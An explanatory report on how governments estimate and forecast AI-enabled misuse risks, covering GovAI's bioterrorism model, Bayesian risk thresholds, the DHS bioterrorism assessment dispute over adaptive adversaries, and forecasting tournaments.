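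The results for "current" AI are out of date. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and by autumn 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks it attempted. The best recorded score on BountyBench was 12.5%, but its public ranking already lacked newer models. The estimates for an AI that can do the hardest tasks are higher still, and they are probably the better guide to late 2026 because scores are rising so fast.

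### The GovAI bioterrorism model

Cybercrime leaves a record of past attacks, but nobody has yet caused an epidemic through terrorism. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, therefore started by counting the people who might be able to cause one. The report, published by the non-profit GovAI, considers only individuals and very small groups who make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people.

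Righetti considers what would follow if AI passed two tests. To pass the first, AI would have to raise the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by ten percentage points in a controlled trial. To pass the second, it would have to help such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security experts rated satisfactory. The table gives Righetti's inputs, with an arrow marking each change that would follow from passing the tests.

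| Input | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also overcome the practical obstacles and avoid arrest | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

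Without AI, about 20,000 biologists could do it (150,000 × 20% × 67%). At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make about 0.006 attempts a year. The other two groups bring the total to about 0.008, or one attempt every 120 years. Righetti gives each attempt a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the annual risk is about 0.16%. With AI, the same multiplication gives about 1.1%. The report's simulation produced nearly the same figures, 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with it, a sevenfold increase.

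The inputs come partly from expert opinion and partly from reference classes, which are groups of past events similar enough to suggest a rate. To estimate the chance of getting past the practical obstacles, Righetti looked at a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in which 26% of lone individuals had succeeded. Plots against US presidents gave a lower limit of 6%, and sophisticated heists gave an upper limit of 78%. Choosing a figure from such a wide range takes a great deal of judgement. Righetti chose 26% for most people, partly because anyone skilled enough to make the virus is probably more capable than the average plotter.

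The weakest input is the estimate of how many people would try. Some of the comparisons suggest 0.01 attempts per million people a year and others 0.1, which changes the final risk estimate by the same factor of ten. Secrecy makes this range harder to narrow. The public record contains about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people intending to use it was above ten a year.

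The trial result accounts for only part of the sevenfold increase in estimated annual risk. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, from 1% to 11%, the annual risk goes from 0.16% to about 0.47%, a threefold increase. The rest comes from Righetti's further assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. Those assumptions are reasonable, but no trial of graduates would test them. The planning test does not change the planning row of the table. Righetti reasons that AI would help people plan, but that the additional people who could now make a virus would be less exceptional, and that these effects roughly cancel out.

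The report estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, and values the difference at about $100 billion. These figures probably understate the averages. Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, so the stated risks imply about 4,000 deaths a year without AI and 26,000 with it. The report's lower figures are the simulation's medians, which fall below the average when a few outcomes are extremely bad.

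Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined median was 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it. They had read Righetti's figures first, which may have made their estimates more alike. Even so, some pairs of reviewers gave non-overlapping ranges for the same input. A separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, found a similar rise, from 0.3% to 1.5%, for a broader class of human-caused epidemics.

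No published trial has shown that AI passes Righetti's laboratory test. The closest, the Active Site trial of 2025, found no significant difference between its two groups, but it had too few successes to rule out a substantial benefit from AI.

GovAI's approach of counting people can estimate the risk of attacks that a group has never carried out, though the estimate depends heavily on guesses about intent. SaferAI's method multiplies a group's baseline risk by the uplift. If amateurs have never sabotaged a uranium plant, their baseline is zero, so the estimate is zero whatever the uplift. SaferAI acknowledges that its models struggle with such cases, which is a serious limitation for defence planning.

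GovAI has since used a similar conversion for computer worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the risk in 2026 if the AI capability behind such worms were widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of an attack causing at least $10 billion of damage roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. They disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most, so a government may still be unsure what to do about a risk even when experts agree on its size.

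### Setting thresholds with Bayesian networks

A government or developer might want to decide in advance what level of risk would make it act. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed the cyber thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and found that most describe a capability in words. Microsoft's refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill, which two careful readers could interpret differently. The threshold set by Magic, a smaller developer, includes a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. This measures the attacker's costs, so a planner would still have to estimate the harm.

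Jackson and colleagues propose basing thresholds on Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts affect others and a set of probabilities for each arrow. When someone learns one fact, the network updates the probabilities of the others.

In a small invented network, there is a 30% chance that a new model gives phishing gangs real help. If it does, the chance of more than $1 billion in losses this year is 20%. Otherwise it is 5%, so the overall chance is 9.5%. The model then takes a test that models pass 90% of the time if they give the gangs real help and 40% of the time if they don't. If it passes, the chance that it gives real help rises to 49%, and the chance of the large loss rises to about 12.4%. If it fails, the chance of the loss drops to 6%. A government that had set its threshold for action at 10% would therefore act if the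 model passed, but wait if it failed.

SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simplified ones that only calculate forwards from a benchmark score to expected harm. Jackson and colleagues want networks that combine different kinds of evidence, including red-team results, and update as new information arrives. That would suit a ministry that receives incident reports every week. However, somebody has to estimate probabilities for each extra arrow, and it's easy to count the same evidence twice. If the model in the example passed a second test of much the same skill, and the network treated the tests as independent, the chance of the large loss would rise to about 15% even though the second test added little information.

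A network can be used to estimate risk, but people must decide how much risk is acceptable. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators can enforce this limit because engineers can test components and airlines fly millions of hours. A government could set an equally strict limit for AI misuse, but it couldn't show that a model met it.

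### The case for and against publishing numbers

Putting numbers on a risk shows how far apart two estimates are. Righetti estimates that 981,000 people could carry out the attack after AI passes both tests, while the median expert reviewer said 350,000. Readers can then work out which input explains the difference and look for evidence about it. Two people who agree that the risk is "significant" may differ by more than that without realising it. Murray and colleagues add that a number can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage from cyberattacks and annual losses hardly change, its developers have to explain why.

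SaferAI points out that nuclear power and aviation both moved from describing risks in words to estimating them in numbers, and refined their methods over decades. The precedent is imperfect for AI misuse because attackers, unlike mechanical faults, might adapt to a safety study's findings.

The danger is that people will quote "1.05% a year" without its range of 0.15% to 12.75%. Splitting a risk into parts can also make a guess look more rigorous than it is. A commenter on the SaferAI post suspected that describing an AI model in detail and asking experts directly about the outcome would work better. That would avoid relying on the weak connection between benchmark scores and risk, though readers would learn less about why the experts disagreed. The GovAI review used some of both approaches. Participants could depart from the risk model's result in their final estimate, and most stayed fairly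 close to it.

Sorting likelihoods into wide bands is one way to avoid false precision. Murray and colleagues describe a method whose bands cover whole orders of magnitude. Under this method, GovAI's result would be a rise from roughly one in a thousand to one in a hundred per year, which is about as precise as the evidence allows.

A very uncertain estimate can still be enough to make some decisions. In the invented example at the start, the expected damage was $72m a year, give or take a factor of nine. A defence that halves the damage would save between $4m and about $320m a year. If it costs $2m a year, it is worth buying even at the low end of that range. It may not be worth buying at $30m a year, so the planner should find out which factor contributes most to the uncertainty before spending the money.

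## What changes when the adversary adapts to the assessment?

A defence that halves the damage from one kind of attack prevents less damage than expected if the attacker switches to another kind. Unlike a storm, a terrorist group can study defences and attack where they don't reach. Analysts were arguing about how to account for this long before frontier models existed, in a dispute over the first bioterrorism risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

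### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

In 2004 a presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefence spending. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a contractor, carried out the first assessment, which appeared in 2006 and ranked 28 biological agents by risk.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) explains how the ranking worked. Analysts built an event tree, a diagram that starts with a group deciding to attack and branches at each later step, with a probability on every branch. Dozens of weapons specialists estimated how likely terrorists were to choose a given target, choose a given agent and obtain it. Computer models estimated the deaths and other losses at the end of each path. The analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path by the losses at its end, then added up the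 results for all paths that used the same agent.

Engineers use the same technique, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), for accidents at nuclear power plants. In slides that DHS (2008) later released, a Battelle scientist told reviewers that extending it to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward".

DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method behind its bioterrorism risk assessment. An interim report in early 2007 found the method adequate but incomplete. The final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support. The review committee unanimously advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected these faults.

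The committee's main objection was that the event tree treated terrorists' decisions as chance events. The National Research Council argued that the probability of an intelligent adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

In a hypothetical case, experts give a 10% chance of an attack with agent X, which would kill 10,000 people, and a 10% chance of one with agent Y, which would kill 8,000. The expected loss is 1,800 deaths. The government then buys a vaccine that makes X harmless. If the group that would have used X switches to Y, the chance of an attack with Y rises to 20% and the expected loss is 1,600 deaths, 200 fewer than before the vaccine. An assessment that kept the chance of an attack with Y at 10% would put the expected loss at 800, a reduction of 1,000.

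The committee also criticised DHS for setting the total risk at 100 and reporting each agent's risk as a share of it. An official could see that one agent accounted for a fifth of the risk, but not whether that meant two expected deaths a year or 20,000, so they couldn't judge whether a defence was worth its price.

Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, added an analogy with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing aircraft as the weapon, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because an event tree adds up all its paths, so a thousand unlikely plots can still amount to a large total risk. But it does show what goes wrong when the probabilities ignore the attacker's reasons, since al-Qaeda picked that combination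 for the damage it would do.

### The department's reply

DHS (2008) rejected most of the criticism. It accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors, which it said did not affect the relative results. It also said the committee had reviewed a disease model proposed for the 2008 edition instead of the one used in 2006. The assessment is classified, so outsiders can't easily settle these points.

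The first of DHS's two arguments about intelligent adversaries was that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they estimated probabilities. An estimate of 10% could therefore summarise a judgement about how a group makes decisions. According to DHS, committee member Stephen Pollock had defended this possibility at a meeting in February 2007.

The second argument was that the committee's preferred models assume too much knowledge. In these models, the terrorist picks whatever causes the most damage, but a bioterrorist attack involves many steps whose effects are hard to foresee. The US government had spent a decade on modelling and still could not always predict the consequences, and DHS believed that terrorists would have no such models. An analyst would therefore need to know what damage the terrorists expected to cause, and DHS said the data for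 that did not exist.

DHS also had Detlof von Winterfeldt, a professor at the University of Southern California, and Barry Ezell, a US Army analyst, poll seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that PRA and event trees were useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two wanted to keep these methods and add others. The specialists were not necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment, so the poll supports the general technique more than DHS's use of it. Both sides had some stake in the outcome. Von Winterfeldt directed a research centre whose economic models DHS planned to use, and committee members had helped develop the alternatives that the committee recommended.

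Ezell and von Winterfeldt accepted that attackers respond to defences. They proposed estimating attack probabilities under current defences and re-estimating them after each change. That works for describing the present risk, but a planner choosing a defence needs to know the probabilities that would follow from each choice, and an update every two years comes too late. The analysts could instead repeat the estimate in advance for every defence under consideration, which would be much of what the committee had asked for.

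DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", leaving itself to decide which ones qualified.

### Brown and Cox's argument

The dispute moved to the journal *Risk Analysis*. In 2010 Ezell and colleagues wrote there that a probability for a terrorist attack depends on the assessor's knowledge in the same way as one for a natural hazard or a machine failure. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, set out to refute this. The National Research Council (2008) lists both of them among its committee's thirteen members. Their argument has four premises:

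1. Attackers choose what to do on the basis of what they know.
2. They may know, or guess, what the defender's assessment says.
3. They may also learn things before they attack that the defender doesn't know.
4. The probabilities that govern their choice can therefore differ from the defender's, even if the defender's experts are unbiased and well calibrated.

Brown and Cox conclude that a defender who spends money according to its own probabilities may protect the wrong things.

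To support the second premise, they imagine a defender who ranks five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker chooses the third. The attacker's knowledge of the ranking has made it wrong, because the attacks ranked most likely now have no chance of happening.

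A less confident attacker might trust the defender's experts and choose the attack those experts rank as most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be self-fulfilling, and a list in random order would predict the attack just as well, because the attacker would choose whatever came first. The defender's predictions would look excellent, although the assessment had influenced the attacker's choice of target.

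Keeping the ranking secret prevents both effects, but the third premise still applies. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success is high enough. Suppose an attack on a guarded site has a 20% chance of success on 99 days out of 100 and a 90% chance on the other day, perhaps because of a staff shortage. The average is about 21%, but an attacker who can recognise the day when the site is weakest and wait for it has a 90% chance. An analyst who doesn't know how patient the attacker is can't tell which figure belongs in the risk formula.

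### Two attacks and one budget

Their main example has two possible attacks, A and B. Everyone agrees at the start that A has a 30% chance of succeeding and B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either target. The attacker can carry out only one attack and cares only whether it succeeds.

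Under an ordinary analysis, the defender expects the attacker to choose B, which is more likely to succeed, and so should spend the whole budget on stopping it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker carries it out. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The overall chance of a successful attack using A is therefore 12% (40% × 30%).

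Guarding B heavily saves 900,000 lives in the 60% of cases where B goes ahead, or 540,000 on average. It saves nobody if the attacker turns to A. Guarding both lightly saves 800,000 lives in the 72% of cases where either attack succeeds, or 576,000 on average. Following the ordinary analysis therefore saves 36,000 fewer lives on average, even though both of its starting probabilities were correct.

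The ordinary analysis is right if the attacker can't learn much. Suppose research could raise the attacker's estimate of B's chance of success to 80% or lower it to 40%, and change the estimate for A to 35% or 25%. B is the better choice in every case, so the attacker always chooses it and the defender should guard it. The table extends Brown and Cox's figures to the expected deaths under each defence.

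| What the attacker can find out | Guard A heavily | Guard B heavily | Guard both lightly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that changes the choice | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, Brown and Cox assume that the attacker picks A if both would work. There is a 28% chance that neither would, in which case the attacker gives up. They say this case poses the lowest risk to the defender and suggest that better-informed attackers may sometimes be less dangerous. Their numbers support this only partly, because there are fewer attacks but every attack that goes ahead succeeds. With no defences, the expected loss would be 720,000 lives, the same as when the attacker can research only B and more than the 600,000 when the attacker can learn nothing useful.

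Historical data can mislead in a similar way. In another of their invented examples, the attackers have sent nearly all their elite members on type A attacks and most of their ordinary members on type B. Type A attacks have succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, so a defender who looked only at these rates would naturally strengthen the defences against A.

| Attackers | Success at A | Success at B |
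| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

If new defences push the attackers from A to B, both groups' success rates roughly double. The overall figures reflect which people the attackers sent to A and which to B, and the defender could not see those assignments.

In a letter to the journal, Ezell and Collins complained that such "toy examples" don't show that the alternatives would work on a real terrorism assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that a small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right that it is enough to disprove the claim that terrorists pose no special problem for this kind of probability, but it can't show how often real assessments go wrong, or by how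 much.

Ezell and Collins also repeated that intelligence analysts take terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. This seems too strong, because an analyst who didn't know whether B would work, but knew that the attacker could find out, would correctly put the chance of an attack on A at 40%. Brown and Cox themselves say that such modelling is possible and that the quality of PRA depends on how analysts do it. The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests, mainly about whether a specialist who gives a single probability has worked through what the attacker might learn.

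### Models in which the attacker chooses

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 review, proposes three replacements for the fixed probabilities. The simplest keeps the event tree but has terrorists choose the branch with the greatest expected damage at each of their decisions. Commercial software can already do this.

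The second is an attacker-defender model with three stages. The defender invests in protection that is too large to hide. The attacker sees it and chooses the most damaging attack available. The defender then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The planner looks for the defence *d* that makes the worst attack *a* as mild as possible:

best defence = the *d* with the smallest value of max over *a* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigation(*d*, *a*)]

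Suppose now, using Brown and Cox's numbers, that the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible and can see the defences, but can't do research. If the defender guards B heavily, attacking B would kill 60,000 people on average (60% × 100,000) and attacking A would kill 300,000 (30% × 1 million), so the attacker chooses A. A planner who assumed that the attacker would stay with B would underestimate the loss fivefold. With light defences at both, the worst attack kills 120,000 on average, so under the model, the defender should split the budget. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, Parnell similarly warns that treating an adversary's decisions like natural hazards can change the ranking and understate the risk.

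Analysts at the Naval Postgraduate School, including Brown, had built more than a hundred prototypes of such models by 2008, so the approach is not confined to toy examples. Its weakness is that it can be too cautious. The committee argued that if the attacker has some aim other than maximum damage, the defender can only do better than the model predicts. Expected deaths would indeed stay within the 120,000 limit. But an attacker who merely wanted to succeed would choose B, and guarding B heavily would have held the loss to 60,000. The planner would have accepted another 60,000 expected deaths to protect against a different kind of attacker.

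The committee's third proposal uses game theory. Analysts generate many versions of the contest with different random values for the damage, solve each one, and count how often each decision is best. This reveals threats that are nearly as serious as the worst one and that a single calculation would miss. The committee did not yet know how long the computations would take for problems of realistic size.

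Brown and Cox recommend robust choice for a defender who doesn't know what the attacker will learn. The defender lists all the attack probabilities that fit the known facts (the uncertainty set) and picks the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. In their example, the chance of an attack on target A may be 0%, 30% or 40%, depending on what the attacker can find out. The worst cases for the three possible defences are 612,000, 342,000 and 144,000 deaths, so the defender chooses the last, guarding both targets lightly.

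Guarding both is the worse choice if the attacker can't learn anything useful, since guarding B alone would then halve the deaths. If the only doubt is whether the attacker can find out about B, a planner who wants to minimise expected deaths should guard both when the chance of that exceeds 62.5%, and B alone when it is lower. Choosing by the worst case avoids having to estimate this chance, but somebody still has to decide which cases are plausible enough to include. If they include every conceivable attacker, the defender will use much of its resources guarding against attackers who don't exist.

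DHS was therefore right that its critics' methods also need judgements about the adversary, and the committee acknowledged this for decision theory and game theory. But in these methods, experts estimate what the attacker wants, what resources it has and what it might find out, and the model calculates the attacker's choice from those estimates. The estimates are uncertain too, but they often change less than the choice does when the defender buys a vaccine or moves its guards.

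Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, explore adversarial risk analysis, a method between the two camps. The defender puts probabilities on the attacker's aims and beliefs, works out the attacker's best choice in each case, and combines the results into a probability for each attack. The method allows for attackers who misjudge the damage they will cause; DHS's main complaint about the worst-case models was that they did not. It also requires more from the experts, who now have to estimate what the attacker believes.

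Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied event trees, game theory and several other methods to one illustrative problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material, and found significant differences in the methods' assumptions and results. A defence ministry could make the same comparison before a large purchase to see how much the choice of method matters. If several methods favour the same defence, the ministry doesn't have to settle which method is best before buying it.

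### If a frontier model does the research

This dispute was not about AI, so its lessons for frontier models are inferences. The most direct lesson concerns DHS's belief that terrorists would lack sophisticated models of an attack's consequences. A frontier model that can gather scattered information, compare plans and write simulations makes that belief less safe than it was in 2008. But the plans that government investigators obtained from chatbots in 2026 contained errors, and an attacker who trusts a wrong answer may choose a worse plan than they would have without the model.

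Letting attackers research more options can also raise the danger without making any single attack easier. Suppose each possible attack has a 30% chance of being workable, independently of the others, and the attacker can check before committing. An attacker who can examine only one option has a 30% chance of finding a workable attack. With three options the chance is 66%, and with ten it is 97%. A trial that gives every participant the same task would miss this kind of uplift, because the benefit comes from choosing the task. Testers could look for it by letting participants choose among several mock targets.

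The effect is probably strongest in cyberattacks. An AI agent can probe a hundred networks and quickly learn which have a weak password, much as Brown and Cox's attacker learns whether B will work. The agents in the July 2026 campaign against Taiwan tried other routes when one closed. In biology, a model can compare plans, but testing one still takes laboratory time. A planner should therefore rely less on fixed attack probabilities for computer networks than for pathogens.

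Estimates based on adversaries' past choices lose the most reliability when adversaries adapt. If criminals have rarely attacked water companies, that may be because such attacks are hard, or because few criminals took the time to study them. Once an AI model can do the studying, only the first explanation is very reassuring. The same doubt applies to the SaferAI risk models, which start from a baseline of attacks without AI.

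Attackers can also choose among AI models, just as they can choose an airport with weak security. The National Research Council describes how, in 1988, terrorists checked a bag containing a bomb onto a flight in Malta, where security was minimal. Staff in Frankfurt and London assumed that somebody had already inspected the bag, and the bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103. An assessor should therefore judge risk by the most permissive of the capable models, whatever safeguards the others have.

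Defenders can ask the same leading models which targets look weakest, then check the suggestions. This is an easy way to find options they had overlooked. If many attackers rely on a few models, their choices may become more predictable, though this would not apply to a state with its own models and specialists.

### Publication and secrecy

An adversary can learn from a published assessment which attacks the defender fears, which it has neglected, and which steps it considers hardest. If the assessment covers frontier models, the adversary can also learn which product gives the most help. The GAO avoided this in its report on the 2026 chatbot tests by not naming which platform gave which result.

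The National Research Council suggests deciding whether to hide information by asking whether it would change how an attacker ranks the possible attacks. Suppose attack X would kill 1,000 people and attack Y 800, before any emergency response. If the response would save 100 people in either case, the attacker prefers X whether or not the response is secret, so secrecy gains little. But if the response would save 700 of X's victims and none of Y's, an attacker who knew this would switch to Y and kill 800 people. Keeping it secret would lead the attacker to choose X and kill 300, saving 500 lives.

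A defender sometimes gains by disclosing its assessment to the attacker. Brown and Cox point out that an attacker who believes the defender has already found and closed the obvious gaps may not think an attack worth attempting. Governments also can't conceal very large programmes. In 2008 the committee remarked that anyone could quickly piece together some of DHS's efforts from the web and the press. A frontier model can do this faster, and it might reconstruct much of a secret ranking from public budgets and reports, in which case classifying the ranking protects it less than it used to.

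Secrecy also has a drawback for defenders, because it makes their assessments harder to check. DHS complained that the outside experts who checked the committee's report couldn't see the assessment itself, so they couldn't tell if the committee had described it wrongly. But DHS had classified the assessment, and DHS's defence of it is just as hard for outsiders to check. DHS also carried out a security review of the committee's report before publication, and the committee then revised a few statements that readers might have misinterpreted. Keeping the estimates secret also makes it harder to compare them later with what happened.

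The people who could reduce the risk may not see the results either. Parnell and colleagues wanted the many public and private bodies whose decisions affect the damage from an attack to use the assessment tool to test their own plans. A hospital can't prepare for a threat it hasn't been told about, and a software company can't repair a flaw that officials won't describe. Officials could meet part of this need by publishing the method, the overall size of the risk and the reasons for major decisions. They could share specific weaknesses privately with whoever has to fix them, and publish them once they are fixed.

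## How are forecasts of misuse made and used?

Models of an adaptive attacker still need estimates of what the attacker wants and how likely it is to act. When data can't supply these, an assessor has to ask people for probabilities. Their answers are far more useful if everyone is asked the same precise question and someone later compares their answers with what happened.

### From a worry to a question

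A forecasting question fixes the event, the threshold at which it counts, the date by which it must happen, and the source that will settle the answer (the resolution). It is reasonable to worry that hostile groups will use AI agents to shut the ports our forces depend on, but without a threshold, date and source, two analysts could argue about this for years without finding out who was right. Three invented questions cover different parts of this worry.

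| | Harm | Use | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | A cyberattack stops cargo handling at one of the country's ten busiest ports | Attackers use AI agents inside a port operator's network | An open-weight model completes a simulated attack on a port's cargo systems without human help |
| Threshold | More than 24 hours without a break | At least one operator | At least five of ten attempts |
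| Date | Before 1 January 2028 | Before 1 January 2028 | Before 1 July 2027 |
| Source | The port authority's public notices | The national cyber agency's published advisories | A government testing institute's published results |

The harm question is closest to what the planner cares about, but a "yes" wouldn't show that AI contributed to the harm. The use question depends on what officials disclose, so an undisclosed intrusion would count as a "no". The capability question is the easiest to settle and probably the first to change, though it involves no adversary. A planner who asks all three can see whether rising capability is leading forecasters to expect more harm.

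Small choices of wording can decide whether an event counts under a forecasting question. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs expert surveys and forecasting contests, asked its panel when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department issued the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the directive didn't count because the models had already been released. That ruling follows the question's wording, but a ministry worried about losing access to a model would have wanted the directive to count.

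Sometimes a question writer can find only indirect indicators. To anticipate the future of risky biological research, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about the number of new virology graduates and seed funding for biotechnology start-ups, which are both easy to count. But more virologists could mean more people able to stop an epidemic as well as more able to cause one, so a forecast of graduate numbers needs a separate argument about what it implies for risk.

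Even experienced question writers have to discard some questions because they are ambiguous or otherwise faulty. The forecasting platform Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in a tournament it ran in early 2026.

### Collecting and combining judgements

People usually answer a survey once, while tournament forecasters answer many questions, update their forecasts as news arrives, and receive scores. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if the event happens, so a price of 12 cents implies a probability of roughly 12%. The price combines opinions automatically and gives more influence to people willing to bet more, but it can be unreliable when few people trade.

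Tournament organisers need a scoring rule that rewards honesty, and the Brier score is one. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is:

expected score = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 20% and reports it expects a score of 0.16. Reporting 0% to sound confident raises the expected score to 0.20, and reporting 50% to sound cautious raises it to 0.25.

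The organiser then has to combine the answers. Suppose three forecasters give 2%, 5% and 20%. The mean is 9% and the median is 5%. The organiser could also weight forecasters by their record. If their past Brier scores are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, and each weight is one divided by the score, the combined forecast is 6%. The median limits the effect of one extreme answer, which matters for rare events because a single forecaster who says 20% can contribute more to the mean than dozens who say 0.1%. But the median also ignores that forecaster's answer if they know something the others don't.

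Adding more forecasters doesn't always improve a combined forecast. Metaculus combined the forecasts of AI systems, using the median for yes-or-no questions. Teams of up to about ten did well, but larger teams did worse because the added members were weaker. Metaculus had picked the top ten by their scores on a separate set of questions. Picking them by their scores on the questions used for the final comparison would have favoured systems that had been lucky on those questions.

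### From a cancelled market to Cosmic Bazaar

The Pentagon's first well-known attempt to use these methods was the Policy Analysis Market, which its research agency, DARPA, was preparing in 2003. Traders would have bought and sold contracts on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. Sample contracts on the market's website included ones on an assassination and a missile attack. On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the market as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading began.

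Critics objected on moral grounds that nobody should profit from a killing. They also feared that terrorists would bet on their own attacks or trade to mislead the government. The designers planned small stakes, which would have limited the profit. A sudden purchase by someone with inside knowledge might also have served as a warning. But public prices would still have shown attackers which events traders thought unlikely. Since nobody ever traded, the episode provides no evidence about how accurate such a market would be.

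The intelligence agencies returned to the idea after a 2011 report for the National Academy of Sciences urged them to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues describe how IARPA, the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, responded with a tournament in which five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. Forecasters in the winning group received a fixed payment regardless of their accuracy, so none could profit from a disaster.

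That group, the Good Judgment Project, built experiments into its entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers 199 questions over two years, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would "resign, lose re-election/confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office before 1 January 2012". The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and to working alone or in groups.

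The best training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from comparable past cases, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised one another's reasoning online. At the end of the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. For yes-or-no questions, the tournament added the errors for both answers, so its scores are double those defined earlier, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.50.

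| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the correct answer a 52% chance scores 0.46, barely better than a coin toss. One who gives it about a 65% chance scores 0.25. Everyone improved as the deadline approached, but the superforecasters did better in the first week than untrained individuals did in the last.

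Teamwork helped more than training. In the second year, training clearly helped people who worked alone, but trained and untrained teams performed equally well. This comparison probably understates the benefit of training, because some people in the "untrained" group had taken a different course the year before.

The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain. The researchers chose them for their skill and then put them in teams together, with no similar group of top performers working alone for comparison. The tournament therefore can't show how much of the lead came from selection and how much from working with other skilled people. But if their first-year success had been mostly luck, their scores should have fallen towards the average in the second year, and they didn't. In their other paper, Mellers and colleagues found that the most accurate forecasters tended to be good at inductive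 reasoning, open to changing their minds and well informed about politics. They also spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often.

A defence ministry can easily copy most of this by training its analysts for a morning, having them work in teams, and scoring their forecasts. But the questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, and forecasters who do well on elections and resignations may not do well on a biological attack several years away.

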